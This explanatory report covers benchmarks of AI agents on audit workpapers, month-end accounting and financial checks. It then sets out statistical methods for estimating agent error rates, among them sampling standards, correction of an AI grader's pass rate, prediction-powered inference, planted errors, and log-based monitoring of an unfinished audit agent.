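A reviewer would probably find the wrong total by adding up the column. The other failures are harder to see because the workpaper looks complete and its figures may all be correct. Huang and colleagues don't say how often each type of failure occurred, so a firm can use the list to decide what reviewers should look for, but not to predict how many errors they will find.

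### When an agent reviews the work

Audit firms expect senior staff to review junior staff's work, and an agent might do part of that review. For each of the 45 review tasks, Huang and colleagues took a workpaper that a randomly chosen model had completed in the main test. They gave the same workpaper and supporting files to ten models and told them to correct any errors and keep what was right.

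Before review, 13 of the workpapers (28.89%) passed every check. After Opus 5.5 reviewed them, 28 (62.22%) did. With each of the other nine models as reviewer, between 33% and 47% passed. Astra, for instance, raised the number only from 13 to 15.

Review raised the average score for every model but lowered the scores of some workpapers. A reviewing agent can therefore introduce errors into correct work. Each model attempted each review task once, so the test doesn't show whether a second review would find the same errors.

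The Opus 5.5 result after review was also about seven points below the 69.17% it scored when filling in workpapers from scratch. With only 45 review attempts, that difference may be chance, but there is no sign here that review by the best model raises other models' work above the standard of its own. Seventeen of the 45 reviewed workpapers still failed at least one check, and a person would have to find them.

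### How far the audit results apply

The files are cleaner than a real client's. Huang and colleagues scored only sections with well-defined answers and excluded any part of a workpaper affected by missing or inconsistent information. Agents also received the audit plan and the list of procedures, which auditors have to work out in a real engagement. These choices make the scoring fairer but probably also make the tasks easier than ordinary audit work.

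Auditors spend weeks asking the client and its bank for documents, which no task tests. Some audit software can only be operated on screen with a mouse and keyboard. When Astra completed eight workpapers that way, four passed, close to its usual result on the same tasks. But it took 283 minutes, compared with 65 when it could run commands directly. Eight workpapers are too few to tell whether working through the screen affects accuracy.

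Huang and Babu did the research while working at Modus, an audit software company, and five of the other six authors list it as their employer. Modus has a commercial interest in how well people think agents perform audits. But the tasks, rubrics and grading code are public, so other researchers can rerun the test. There is no accuracy figure for human auditors on the same workpapers, so the results can't show whether a 69% strict pass rate is better or worse than what a junior auditor would achieve before review.

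### Closing the books at the end of a month

Benchek and colleagues tested agents on the accounting that companies do before an audit. *APEX-Accounting* has 160 tasks from ten invented companies, each at the end of a month. Agents reconcile accounts, record transactions, explain variances and calculate accruals. They get a short request with no list of files or explanation of the method, and have to find the relevant files themselves, seven or eight on average.

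Nine models attempted each of 160 tasks eight times. Claude Fable 5 had the highest average, meeting 56.4% of the checks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest pass^8, the share of tasks a model fully completed in all eight runs, at 2.6%, or about four tasks. Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest pass@8, the share fully completed in at least one of the eight runs, at 21.5%. There were 93 tasks that no model fully completed in any run.

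One practice task shows that an agent can complete a reconciliation that balances and still miss the error. A law firm pays some costs for its clients and expects to recover them, so it should record them as an asset. The agent, Muse Spark 1.1, had to compare the firm's list of these costs with its general ledger and check that the firm had classified its costs correctly. The list and the ledger both showed a balance of $0.00.

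The two figures agreed only because the firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 of outside lawyers' fees as its own expense, so the money was missing from both. The agent found the bills but did not open the document that allowed the firm to recover the fees. It treated the zero balance as evidence that the accounts needed no adjustment. It met 11 of the 24 checks.

To see whether such mistakes were typical, Benchek and colleagues had an AI grader classify 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models. Reasoning errors accounted for 59% to 79% of each model's failures, and no failures came from misusing a tool. The agent often found the right documents and calculated the right intermediate figures, but then applied the wrong basis or authority. Claude Fable 5, for example, treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted to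 a particular purpose.

This pattern suggests that giving agents better search tools won't be enough. Benchek and colleagues also ran eight of the models in a second software framework, which could hand parts of a task to additional agents. Average scores rose by only 1.2 percentage points. Grok 4.5 improved by 7.5 points, and none of the other changes was statistically significant.

### Why the two benchmarks give such different scores

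Models released after the original test have done somewhat better. Mercor, which built the test with the finance software firm Ramp, lists Opus 5.5 at 61.8%, Fable 5.1 at 61.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 57.9% in its *APEX Benchmarks*. The margins of error are about four points, so the order of these three is uncertain.

Opus 5.5 met about 62% of the checks in the accounting benchmark and 96% in the audit workpaper benchmark. For the workpapers, the agent had a template with the procedures written out, but it had to decide for itself how to do the accounting tasks. The developers also selected the accounting tasks for difficulty, keeping those on which three earlier models had scored poorly. Reasoning effort doesn't explain the lower accounting score, because Opus 5.5 ran at maximum effort on those tasks and only medium effort on the workpapers.

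Neither score estimates how often an agent would be right in an ordinary finance department. A company's routine work may be much easier than the tasks in the accounting benchmark, and its records may be much messier than the files in the audit benchmark. *APEX-Accounting* also leaves out audit, tax, work that covers several related companies, and tasks where the right response would be to ask a colleague a question.

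The accounting benchmark has changed since the first results. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* describes a set of 100 tasks with 1,475 checks, on which the highest score is 71.5%. Part of the rise from 61.8% may come from the change of tasks, so the rise doesn't measure how much agents improved. Even on the newer set, the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first attempt, and the gap between the share they solve at least once and the share they solve every time widens with more attempts.

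### How accountants did on similar tasks

An agent's low score on a hard test doesn't mean that people would do better. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, reports an experiment in which Mercor gave simplified versions of four of its accounting tasks to 12 licensed accountants. The accountants, who averaged about five and a half years of experience and worked without AI, met about 37% of the checks, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

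On these four tasks, the agent was more accurate than the accountants and perfectly consistent. It cost $0.21 per check met, compared with $10.35 for the accountants. A year and a half earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average.

The experiment favoured the agent in some ways. The tasks came from a benchmark designed to expose models' mistakes, so they contained many small requirements, and overlooking one number could make several later figures wrong. The task writers expected junior accountants to score only about 30%. In an office, the accountants could have asked colleagues for help and would have known the company's history.

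Barton says the results do not mean that accountants are replaceable, because the tasks mainly tested careful searching and following instructions. Mercor, which sells data for developing AI models, also has an interest in the subject. The study does establish that an agent's failure rate alone is a poor reason to prefer human work. A finance department that rejects an agent for its mistakes should measure its staff on the same tasks with the same rubric.

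In the same experiment, Opus 5 passed every attempt at four simplified tasks, but it met only 54.5% of the checks on the original benchmark. A firm could see an agent complete a few simple month-end tasks perfectly every time and still have little idea how it would handle harder ones.

### Checking figures in company filings

Auditors also check that published figures agree with one another, for example that the parts of a balance sheet add up to the reported total. Peng and colleagues tested agents on this with their 67 checks on US company filings. For each check, an agent had to find the figure the company reported and recalculate it from related figures. The answer counted as correct only if both values were right and the output had the required format.

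One study combined six models with five software frameworks and ran each of the 30 combinations three times. The best combination got 54.73% of the checks right. Most failures were calculation errors, but some agents returned their answers in an invalid format. With ReAct, the simplest of the frameworks, this happened in 21.7% of cases on average, and in 59.2% when the model was DeepSeek-V3.2.

Formatting failures help explain why the framework mattered so much more here than in Benchek and colleagues' test. A framework that makes an agent return complete and valid output can prevent many failures, and two of the five frameworks did this almost every time. It helps less when the agent has chosen the wrong accounting treatment. A firm should test the whole system it plans to use, because the model's published score may come from different software.

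Claude Sonnet 5 seems to have mostly succeeded and failed on the same checks in each run, as Opus 5.5 did on many of the audit workpapers. It got between 43.8% and 49.8% of the checks right, depending on the framework. If it had about the same chance on every check, the standard deviation of its total across runs would be around six percentage points. The actual standard deviations were between 0.9 and 3.8 points, although three runs give only a rough estimate.

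Success at one kind of financial work did not reliably predict success at another. Peng and colleagues also tested the 30 combinations on trading, hedging and writing market reports, and a different one came first on each task. Auditing results were significantly related only to the quality of the market reports. A bank that already uses an agent for trading analysis would still need to test it before using it to check accounts.

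Arithmetic checks of this kind don't show whether an agent can detect deliberate misstatement, since fraudulent accounts may still add up. *AuditFraudBench*, a separate benchmark by Liu and colleagues, covers fraudulent misstatements. Huang and colleagues say it tests audit judgement using company filings and evidence from regulators.

### Longer work and newer models

Agents do less well when a task takes a person several days. *DeepFinance* (Sonwalkar, 2026) tested 22 model configurations on 21 investment banking and private equity tasks, such as examining a company before a purchase. The tasks take a professional 27.1 hours on average, and each has about 84 checks. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort did best, meeting 57.6% of the checks, though chance could explain its lead over the next three configurations.

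Sonwalkar also found that leading models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, or found evidence that should have affected a decision but did not act on it. These failures closely resemble those in the month-end accounting tasks.

The most recent scores come from financial research. On 19 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent* benchmark with 69.47% accuracy, followed by Gemini 4 Neon at 68.56% and Opus 5.5 at 67.85%. These scores suggest that the two newer models were only slightly ahead of Opus 5.5 on financial research. The benchmark tests financial analysts' tasks, so it doesn't measure how the newer models would perform on audit workpapers.

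### What a firm can learn from its own trial

None of these benchmarks includes a real client who sends the wrong file, answers a question vaguely or takes a week to reply. An audit firm could test agents under these conditions by running one on a real engagement alongside the audit staff. If the agent and the staff work separately, a senior auditor can compare their workpapers without knowing which are the agent's. Where the workpapers differ, someone has to check the evidence, because the staff may have made the mistake.

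The firm should also record every time a person steps in. Suppose an agent completes 40 workpapers and a reviewer finds errors in two. That result is much less impressive if staff had already pointed the agent to missing documents on 15 of the others, because those interventions take time and some of the 15 would probably have failed without them. Running part of the work again would show whether the agent reaches the same conclusions.

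A published account of such a trial can show that agents can do certain tasks with a real client's records, and where they needed help. It is much weaker evidence of how often they make errors, because the firm chooses the client, the tasks and the results it publishes, and it may want to promote its technology. One engagement also contains only a few workpapers of each type, so an agent that made no mistakes on two revenue workpapers could still fail often on the next client's revenue.

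## Estimating error rates from a limited number of expert checks

An agent that gets half of all revenue workpapers wrong would still complete two in a row correctly a quarter of the time. A firm that wants stronger evidence than two correct workpapers needs its experts to check more of the agent's work, and their time is expensive. The number of checks depends on how low an error rate the firm wants to establish, how much the tasks vary, and whether an AI grader can do some of the checking.

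### When the checks find no errors

If an agent gets a proportion p of its tasks wrong and an expert checks n of them at random, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For more than about 30 checks, it is close to:

upper limit = 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 60 checks without an error, the limit is about 5%. The agent may make no errors, but an agent with a 5% error rate would have nearly a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 60 checks.

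Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes about 300 checks that find no errors. At half an hour each, these checks take 150 hours of expert time. Auditors need an estimated 8 to 12 hours to complete a revenue workpaper, so redoing 300 of them would take at least 2,400 hours. In practice, a firm can establish a very low error rate only for short tasks that it performs often.

Every error found raises the limit, and with it the number of checks needed to support the same claim.

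| Errors found | 95% upper limit after 60 checks | Checks needed for a limit of 5% | Checks needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 10.1% | 124 | 628 |

Auditors already reason this way when they test whether a company's staff follow its procedures. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the US regulator PCAOB, gives the example of an auditor who tolerates a failure rate of up to 5%. If a sample of 60 cases contains no failures, the auditor may accept the risk that the true rate exceeds 5%. If it contains two or more, the auditor may judge that risk too high.

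The total number of tasks has almost no effect on the upper limit for the error rate unless that total is very small. If 60 checks find no errors, the limit is about 5% whether the agent completed 1,000 tasks or 100,000. But if a firm had only 100 complex tasks in a month and found no errors in 60 of them, it could be 95% confident that the other 40 contained at most three errors. This applies only to that month's tasks, and the limit on the agent's error rate for future tasks is still about 5%.

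The firm should set the number of checks in advance. If it keeps checking until it gets 60 clean results in a row, even a poor agent will eventually pass.

### Dividing the checks between kinds of task

The invented firm from earlier has 900 routine tasks a month, of which its agent gets 93% right, and 100 complex tasks, of which it gets 33% right. If its experts check a random sample from each stratum, the firm can combine the results with the weighted formula given earlier. The variance of the resulting estimate of overall accuracy is:

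Var(A) = w₁²a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + w₂²a₂(1 − a₂)/n₂ + …

Here w is a stratum's share of all tasks, a is its accuracy and n is the number of checks in it. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

Suppose the experts have time for 200 checks. They could divide the checks between the two strata evenly or in proportion to the number of tasks in each.

| | In proportion | Evenly |
|---|---|---|
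| Routine tasks checked | 180 | 100 |
| Complex tasks checked | 20 | 100 |
| Standard error, routine accuracy | 1.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Standard error, complex accuracy | 10.5 points | 4.7 points |
| Standard error, overall accuracy | 2.0 points | 2.3 points |
| Standard error, accuracy by value | 9.6 points | 4.3 points |

The even split makes the overall figure slightly less precise but more than halves the uncertainty about complex tasks, which account for most of the money. If accuracy on complex tasks fell from 33% to 13%, the firm would probably notice with 100 checks a month, but with only 20 it could easily mistake the fall for chance.

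An even split here means checking every complex task in the month, so the firm knows exactly how many were wrong. The 4.7 points are the firm's uncertainty about how the agent will do on similar tasks later.

The firm must still weight the results by each task type's share of the month's work. The experts would find about 93 routine tasks and 33 complex ones correct, or 126 out of 200. That is 63%, but the agent's accuracy on the month's work is 87%.

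*ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the sampling standard of Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, likewise allows auditors to divide items into groups with similar characteristics, often by value, so that they can use a smaller sample without taking more risk. They can apply each group's results only to that group.

### Monetary unit sampling

Auditors usually want to know how much money is misstated rather than how many entries are wrong. In monetary unit sampling, they treat each pound in the accounts as a separate item, select pounds at random and check the invoice or balance that contains each one. A £200,000 invoice is therefore 100 times as likely to be selected as a £2,000 invoice.

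To set the sample size, the auditor chooses a tolerable misstatement, the largest total error the auditor is prepared to accept in the items being tested. If the auditor expects no errors, the calculation is:

n = factor × total value / tolerable misstatement

For 95% confidence, the factor is 3.0, the same as in the 3/n rule. The hypothetical firm's tasks are worth £21.8 million a month. With a tolerable misstatement of £1 million, it needs 3.0 × 21.8 / 1 = 65.4 selections, rounded up to 66.

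Dividing £21.8 million by 66 gives an interval of about £330,000. The firm lists the tasks with a running total of their values, picks a random point within the first £330,000, and selects the task where the total reaches that point and every £330,000 after it. A £200,000 task has about a 61% chance of selection and a £2,000 task about 0.6%, so the sample will contain about 61 complex tasks and five routine ones. Any task larger than the interval is certain to be selected.

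Audit firms' sampling tools give sample sizes similar to those from the formula above. For FRC's *Thematic Review* (2023), the regulator entered the same example into the tools of seven large audit firms. The example had £31.5 million of items, performance materiality of £1.2 million (an amount set below overall materiality) and no evidence from other tests. The tools gave between 71 and 79 selections, and the formula gives 79.

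If a selected task contains an error, the auditor projects it across the interval. Suppose the agent recorded a £2,000 invoice that should have been £1,500. A quarter of the recorded amount is wrong, so the projected error is a quarter of the £330,000 interval, or about £83,000. This would raise the 95% upper limit on total misstatement from just under £1 million to just over £1.1 million. The firm would then need to do more work before it could conclude that the misstatement is tolerable.

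An auditor who expects some errors needs a larger sample from the start. With £200,000 of expected error, the invented firm would need about 97 selections. At its agent's actual error rate, about 41 of the 61 complex tasks in the sample would be wrong. The checks would show within a few days that the agent should not be doing this work, even though the sample was designed to confirm that errors are rare.

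Auditors can also use a smaller sample if other tests have already given them some assurance. The PCAOB describes a model in which the acceptable risk of missing a material error is the product of several risks. An auditor who wants an overall risk of 5% and has no other assurance needs 66 selections. If the auditor believes the company's own controls would catch such errors half the time, the sample can have a 10% risk of missing them, and about 51 selections are enough. If the auditor believes the controls would catch them 90% of the time, 16 are enough.

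A firm could easily misuse this with an agent, for instance by counting arithmetic checks as strong assurance even though they can't detect a cost recorded in the wrong year. The FRC found that some audit teams had made the same kind of mistake by overestimating the assurance from other work and selecting too few items, usually without explaining their reasoning.

### What auditing standards require

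Standards on sampling apply to auditors testing a client's accounts, not to a company monitoring its own agent, but the company can adopt the same rules. An auditor who relies on an agent's work will need evidence of similar quality.

Under the FRC's standard, every item must have a chance of selection, and auditors must obtain evidence that the list they select from is complete. If they can't test an item, perhaps because a document is missing, they must count it as an error. Otherwise, a sample could look better because the most difficult cases had dropped out.

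Auditors must also investigate the cause of each error. They may treat an error as an isolated anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, and only after further work has made them highly certain that it isn't representative of the rest. So a firm that finds its agent has misread a date can't just fix the date and record the check as passed.

A checker can overlook an error even in a perfectly drawn sample. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk and notes that it remains even when an auditor examines every item.

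### Where sampling fits agents badly

An agent often repeats the same mistake on every invoice with a particular layout. Random selection still gives a sound estimate of the month's error rate, but an expert who saves time by checking 60 invoices from ten suppliers learns much less. If the agent reads each supplier's layout always correctly or always wrongly, those 60 checks amount to ten independent ones. If all ten are clean, the upper limit on the error rate is about 26%.

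A random sample may also miss a small supplier. If a month has 1,000 invoices and all five from one supplier are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 73% chance of including none of those five.

When several errors share a cause, the FRC's standard allows auditors to identify and test every item with the same feature. Suppose 200 random checks find five errors, four of them on invoices from the same supplier. The firm then checks all 40 of that supplier's invoices and finds 22 wrong. The other 192 random checks, on invoices from other suppliers, found one error, which suggests about five errors among all 960 of those invoices, including the one already found. The estimated total is 27 errors, of which the firm has found 23 and can correct them.

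*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023), which covers audits of EU-funded spending, similarly separates random errors from systemic ones. Auditors project random errors from the sample to the whole population, then add systemic errors whose extent they have established.

Agents also change between samples. Suppose a firm checks 20 tasks a month for three months and finds no errors, but its supplier updated the model at the start of the third month. Only 20 of the 60 checks apply to the current agent, so the upper limit on its error rate is about 14%, rather than the 5% that all 60 would give. The firm should start a new count after any important change to the model, instructions or tools. It can also run the new version on tasks experts have already checked, which costs much less than checking new ones.

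A sample of an agent's output can't include invoices that the agent lost. The PCAOB similarly notes that auditors can't find debts missing from a company's accounts by sampling the recorded ones. Auditors might instead start with payments made after the year end. To find lost invoices, a firm could select incoming emails, goods receipts or bank payments and trace them to the ledger.

Monetary unit sampling is less likely to select an item if the agent records too small an amount for it. If the agent enters a £200,000 invoice as £2,000, the chance of selection drops from about 61% to 0.6%. Credit notes may have no chance of selection because their values are negative. The EU regulation excludes zero and negative items from the population used to calculate the error rate and lets auditors test them separately.

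### Correcting an AI grader's pass rate

An AI grader can mark every task at little cost, but its mistakes bias the result. A firm can correct for them if it knows two things about the grader: how often it passes good work (its sensitivity, q₁) and how often it fails bad work (its specificity, q₀). If p is the grader's reported pass rate, the corrected rate is:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a grader passes 90% of an agent's outputs. Expert checks show that the grader passes 98% of good work but fails only 60% of bad work. The corrected estimate of the share of good outputs is (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1), or about 86%. In 1,000 outputs, about 862 are good and 138 are bad. The grader passes about 845 of the good ones and 55 of the bad ones, which adds up to the reported 90%.

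In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attribute this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978) and show that the direction of the bias depends on the quality of the work. The grader in this example overstates the pass rate when the true rate is below about 95%. Above that, it understates the rate because it rejects more good outputs than it accepts bad ones. A firm could therefore reject a very good agent because of the grader's mistakes.

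The corrected figure is also uncertain, because the firm has to estimate the grader's error rates from a limited number of expert checks. Lee and colleagues give the variance as:

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of outputs marked only by the grader, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good outputs marked by both the grader and the experts. Suppose the grader alone marks 1,000 outputs, and both mark another 200, of which 28 are bad and 172 good. The standard error of the corrected rate is 3.2 points, compared with 2.4 points if the firm had ignored the grader and used only the experts' 200 marks.

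The grader makes the estimate worse here because it is weak at spotting bad work and the experts saw only 28 bad outputs. Even an unlimited number of grades would reduce the standard error only to 2.7 points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten good and ten bad outputs, to decide how many more of each the experts should mark.

The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad work equally often. For a weak grader it is close to 0, so small errors in the measured rates produce large errors in the result.

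In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI grader caught about a fifth of the known problem patterns in the work of agents that handle transactions with customers. If such a grader flags 2% of outputs and never flags good work, the true error rate is 10%. But if it wrongly flags 2% of good work, the true error rate could be zero. The study did not measure how often its grader wrongly flagged good work, and it presents its correction as only a rough illustration. It concludes that, without separate human checks, a flagged rate near zero provides no useful information about the true error rate.

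The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same on the new work as on the work the experts marked. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction when comparing reviews of scientific papers. An AI model judged whether pairs of comments made similar points, and the researchers measured its error rates on 164 pairs before correcting its results for 65,704. None of the 164 pairs compared two human reviewers, so the study had to assume that the error rates also held for pairs that did. A firm would make a similar assumption if it measured its grader's error rates on routine invoices and then applied the correction to cutoff tests.

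### Prediction-powered inference

The correction above uses the experts' marks only to measure the grader's error rates. It ignores what those marks reveal directly about the agent, such as the fact that 172 of the 200 outputs were good. Prediction-powered inference uses this information too. It starts with the average grade on a large set of outputs, then adds the average difference between the experts' marks and the grader's on a smaller set:

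θ = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ [yⱼ − f(xⱼ)]

The first sum covers the N outputs that only the grader marked, where f(x) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The second covers the n outputs that both the grader and the experts marked, where y is the expert's mark. Suppose the grader passes 90% of the large set. In the smaller set of 200 outputs, it passes 180 and the experts pass 172, so the expert marks differ from the grader's by an average of −4 points. The estimated pass rate is 90% − 4%, or 86%.

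This works even if the grader is biased, because the second sum measures the bias and removes it. The gain in precision depends on how closely the grader follows the experts. A grader that marks at random would add noise, so a later version, PPI++, adjusts the weight given to the grades. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the original method in 2023 and PPI++ in 2024, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

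The table compares the methods for the same grader, with 1,000 outputs marked by the grader alone and 200 marked by both.

| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| AI grader alone | 90% (biased) | 0.9 points |
| Experts alone | 86% | 2.4 points |
| Correction for the grader's error rates | 86% | 3.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 86% | 2.1 points |
| PPI++ | 86% | 1.9 points |

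With PPI++, the 200 expert checks give as precise an estimate as about 320 checks would without the grader. The grader alone has the smallest standard error, but its estimate is about four points too high, and having it mark more outputs won't change that.

The method requires experts to mark a random sample of the same kind of work that the grader marks. If they checked only outputs that the grader had passed, they would find those it wrongly passed but miss those it wrongly failed. In this example, the estimate would be about 84% instead of 86%. Most applications to AI evaluation also assume that earlier results don't affect which tasks the experts check next. Newer versions relax this assumption. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking* ranks language models by people's preferences when earlier answers influence which two models people compare next.

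*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the trade-off behind all these methods. A small set of expert marks gives a noisy estimate, while a large set of AI grades gives a biased one. The best way to combine them depends partly on whether the expert marks are current.

Suppose the agent's true pass rate falls from 86% to 60% after an update, while the grader's error rates stay the same. The grader now reports about 75%. Subtracting the old difference of 4 points gives 71%, which is 11 points too high. Correcting for the grader's error rates gives the right answer, 60%, because this method doesn't depend on how much of the earlier work was good. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, although it is often less precise.

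A firm whose experts check a new random sample every month can use prediction-powered inference, preferably separately for each stratum. If it must rely on last quarter's expert marks, the correction for error rates is safer. Neither method will help if the update also makes the agent's mistakes harder for the grader to spot, so the firm needs some new expert checks after every major change. Both methods also treat the experts' marks as correct.

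### Planting known errors

When an agent makes few mistakes, a random sample of its work contains few errors to test an AI grader on. The firm can plant more, for example by changing a date or attaching the wrong delivery note.

The standard error of the grader's 60% specificity is about 9 percentage points with the 28 bad outputs in the earlier example, and would be about 5 points with 100 planted errors.

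Planted errors also show how far to trust expert checks that find no errors. If reviewers catch a share d of errors, the upper limit on the error rate after n such checks rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d). For example, if reviewers catch 60% of planted errors and find no errors in 60 other checks, the limit is about 8% instead of 5%.

Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many real errors the reviewers missed. Suppose the reviewers find 18 of 30 planted errors and 12 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 12 / 0.6 = 20 real errors, and the reviewers missed about eight. Thirty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the reviewers' success rate, so the number of real errors could plausibly be from about 15 to 28.

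A firm can test an agent that reviews documents in the same way. If the agent catches all 60 planted cutoff errors, the firm can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of errors like those. The agent's error rate on ordinary work also depends on how often such errors occur and how often the agent flags a correct document. The firm should therefore mix the planted errors with clean files and count the false alarms.

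The firm can also test for lost invoices, which won't appear in a sample of the agent's output. It could send 60 test invoices to the address that suppliers use, including some as second attachments and some combined in one file, and check that each one reaches the ledger. The test should run in a copy of the accounting system unless staff can remove the invoices before anyone pays them.

Realistic errors are hard to invent. A person who plants errors in a test may choose ones that are easy to describe and catch, such as wrong totals and mismatched names, which will make the agent appear more reliable than it is. Copying the pattern of errors that experts have found in the agent's real work makes the test more realistic, but still leaves out kinds of error that nobody has noticed.

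## Monitoring agents without knowing the right answers

Expert checks and planted errors cover only a small part of an agent's work, because people have to mark the results or prepare the errors. Software can monitor every run, but only for signs of trouble that are detectable without the right answer. For example, if an agent opens only nine of the ten documents it received, software can detect the omission regardless of what the tenth contains.

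### What software can watch

| Signal | Example | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Missing documents | The file lists ten documents and the agent opened nine | A document that the agent opened but misunderstood |
| Broken arithmetic | The lines of an invoice don't add up to its total | A correct amount in the wrong year |
| Unusual timing | A workpaper that normally takes eight minutes takes 40 seconds | A wrong conclusion reached at the normal speed |
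| Disagreement between runs | The agent accrues £60,000 in two runs and nothing in a third | The same mistake in every run |
| Unfamiliar inputs | A lease arrives among the purchase invoices | A mistake on an ordinary-looking invoice |

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists several other clues to look for in an agent's log, including an agent that repeatedly calls the same failed tool, one that reads only the first line of a longer error message, and instructions with more than one valid interpretation.

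None of these signals proves that the result is wrong. For example, a run may take unusually long because the client sent a long contract. To judge a signal, a firm needs to know how many of the signal's alerts correspond to actual errors and how many errors produce no alert.

### An experiment with an unfinished audit agent

Boston and colleagues tested this kind of monitoring on the 120 bundles of audit documents described earlier. The 100 planted errors were of five types: wrong totals, wrong unit prices, mismatched quantities, mismatched supplier details and dates out of sequence. Each type came in four levels of difficulty, with five bundles at each level. The researchers ran each of these 100 bundles with and without its error, and ran the other 20 only in a clean version, for a total of 220 runs.

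The agent system was at an early stage, and the researchers knew of two faults in the connections between its parts. One part identified each document's type but did not send it to the next part, which therefore read every document as an invoice. Another part was supposed to compare related documents but never received any. It passed everything, and the system reported "no findings generated" for every document, with or without a planted error.

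The researchers wanted to find out whether monitors could diagnose such a system from its logs. They also expected variation in the monitors' findings to distinguish runs with planted errors from clean ones. They used eight monitors based on rules and statistics, and no AI graders, whose inconsistency would have made the variation harder to interpret.

### Within-run, cross-run and structural monitors

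A within-run monitor examines the documents in a single run. The most active one checked whether the values the agent extracted had support in the document. Others looked for documents that stood out from the rest of the run, using a z-score:

z = (x − x̄) / s

Here x is a measurement for one document, such as the percentage of fields the agent filled in, x̄ is the mean for all documents in the run, and s is their standard deviation. If the agent fills in 90% of fields on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a document with 65% of its fields filled in has a z-score of −2.5. Most of the monitors flagged anything more than 2 standard deviations from the mean in the direction that suggests trouble. About 2.3% of measurements from a normal distribution are that far from the mean on one side. The threshold was 3 for some timing measurements, which often include a few very slow cases.

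A cross-run monitor compares a whole run with the other runs:

zᵣ = (x̄ᵣ − x̄₋ᵣ) / s₋ᵣ

Here, x̄ᵣ is the average for run r, while x̄₋ᵣ and s₋ᵣ are the mean and standard deviation of the other runs. The comparison excludes run r because an extreme run would otherwise raise the standard deviation used to judge it, and so look less extreme.

The structural monitor compared the number of documents listed for each run with the number the system processed.

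Boston and colleagues also treat variance as a signal, since an average doesn't show how predictable an agent is. They compare monitors using the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the number of findings per run divided by the mean. A monitor with the same number of findings in every run has a CV of 0, which suggests a permanent fault, while a high CV suggests a problem that comes and goes.

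### Ranking the findings

Boston and colleagues decided which findings people should see by adapting failure mode and effects analysis, a method from industries such as aerospace and medical devices. Engineers list the ways a system can fail, work out the consequences, and rank the failures so they can deal with the worst first. Traditionally, they rank failures by how severe they are, how often they occur and how hard they are to detect. Boston and colleagues instead propose severity, probability and exposure, meaning how much of the system a failure affects and for how long. Their experiment used only severity, because the other two depend on a real deployment.

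They rated findings on the four severity levels described earlier, from L1 (catastrophic) to L4 (negligible). A person investigates critical findings (L2), and software tracks marginal ones (L3).

### What the monitors found

The monitors produced 10,453 findings in the 220 runs, of which 243 were critical and 10,210 marginal.

| Monitor | Findings | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted values without support in the document | 10,057 | L3 |
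| Two other within-run quality monitors | 79 | L3 |
| Unusual timing of processing stages | 74 | L3 |
| Unusually incomplete extraction compared with other runs | 23 | L2 |
| Documents listed but not processed | 220 | L2 |
| Two efficiency monitors | 0 | L3 |

The first monitor averaged 45.7 findings per run, with a coefficient of variation (CV) of only 0.02. It had detected the invoice template that the system applied to every document. Boston and colleagues classed the timing and incomplete-extraction monitors as cross-run. Together, these two produced findings in 41% of runs, with a CV of 1.25. The structural monitor produced exactly one finding in every run. The routing rules sent the 243 critical findings to people, which cut the number of findings to review by a factor of 43.

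Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, the monitors' findings followed the same pattern in clean runs and in runs with planted errors. Boston and colleagues conclude that the broken connections masked the errors, and that a firm should repair such faults before trying to detect mistakes in individual tasks.

### How well the conclusions hold up

Of the 243 findings sent to people, 220 arose because the test software counted hidden files created by macOS and so expected 20 documents per run instead of 10. The system had processed all 10 real documents. Boston and colleagues disclose this in a footnote and point out that without these findings the reduction would be larger, from 10,233 to 23. But a larger reduction is useful only if the remaining findings are the right ones to send to people, and Boston and colleagues do not trace the 23 to individual causes.

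The severity levels don't show that the system can recognise serious problems either. The researchers assigned a level to each monitor in advance, so the routing followed automatically. They report that 24% of the cross-run findings were critical, but this is just the share from the incomplete-extraction monitor (23 of 97). If they had also preset the timing monitor to critical, people would have received 317 findings instead of 243.

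The preset levels also misrouted the most important finding, a real fault in the invoice template that affected every run. All 10,057 findings about it went to automated tracking, while people would have received 220 alerts about hidden files.

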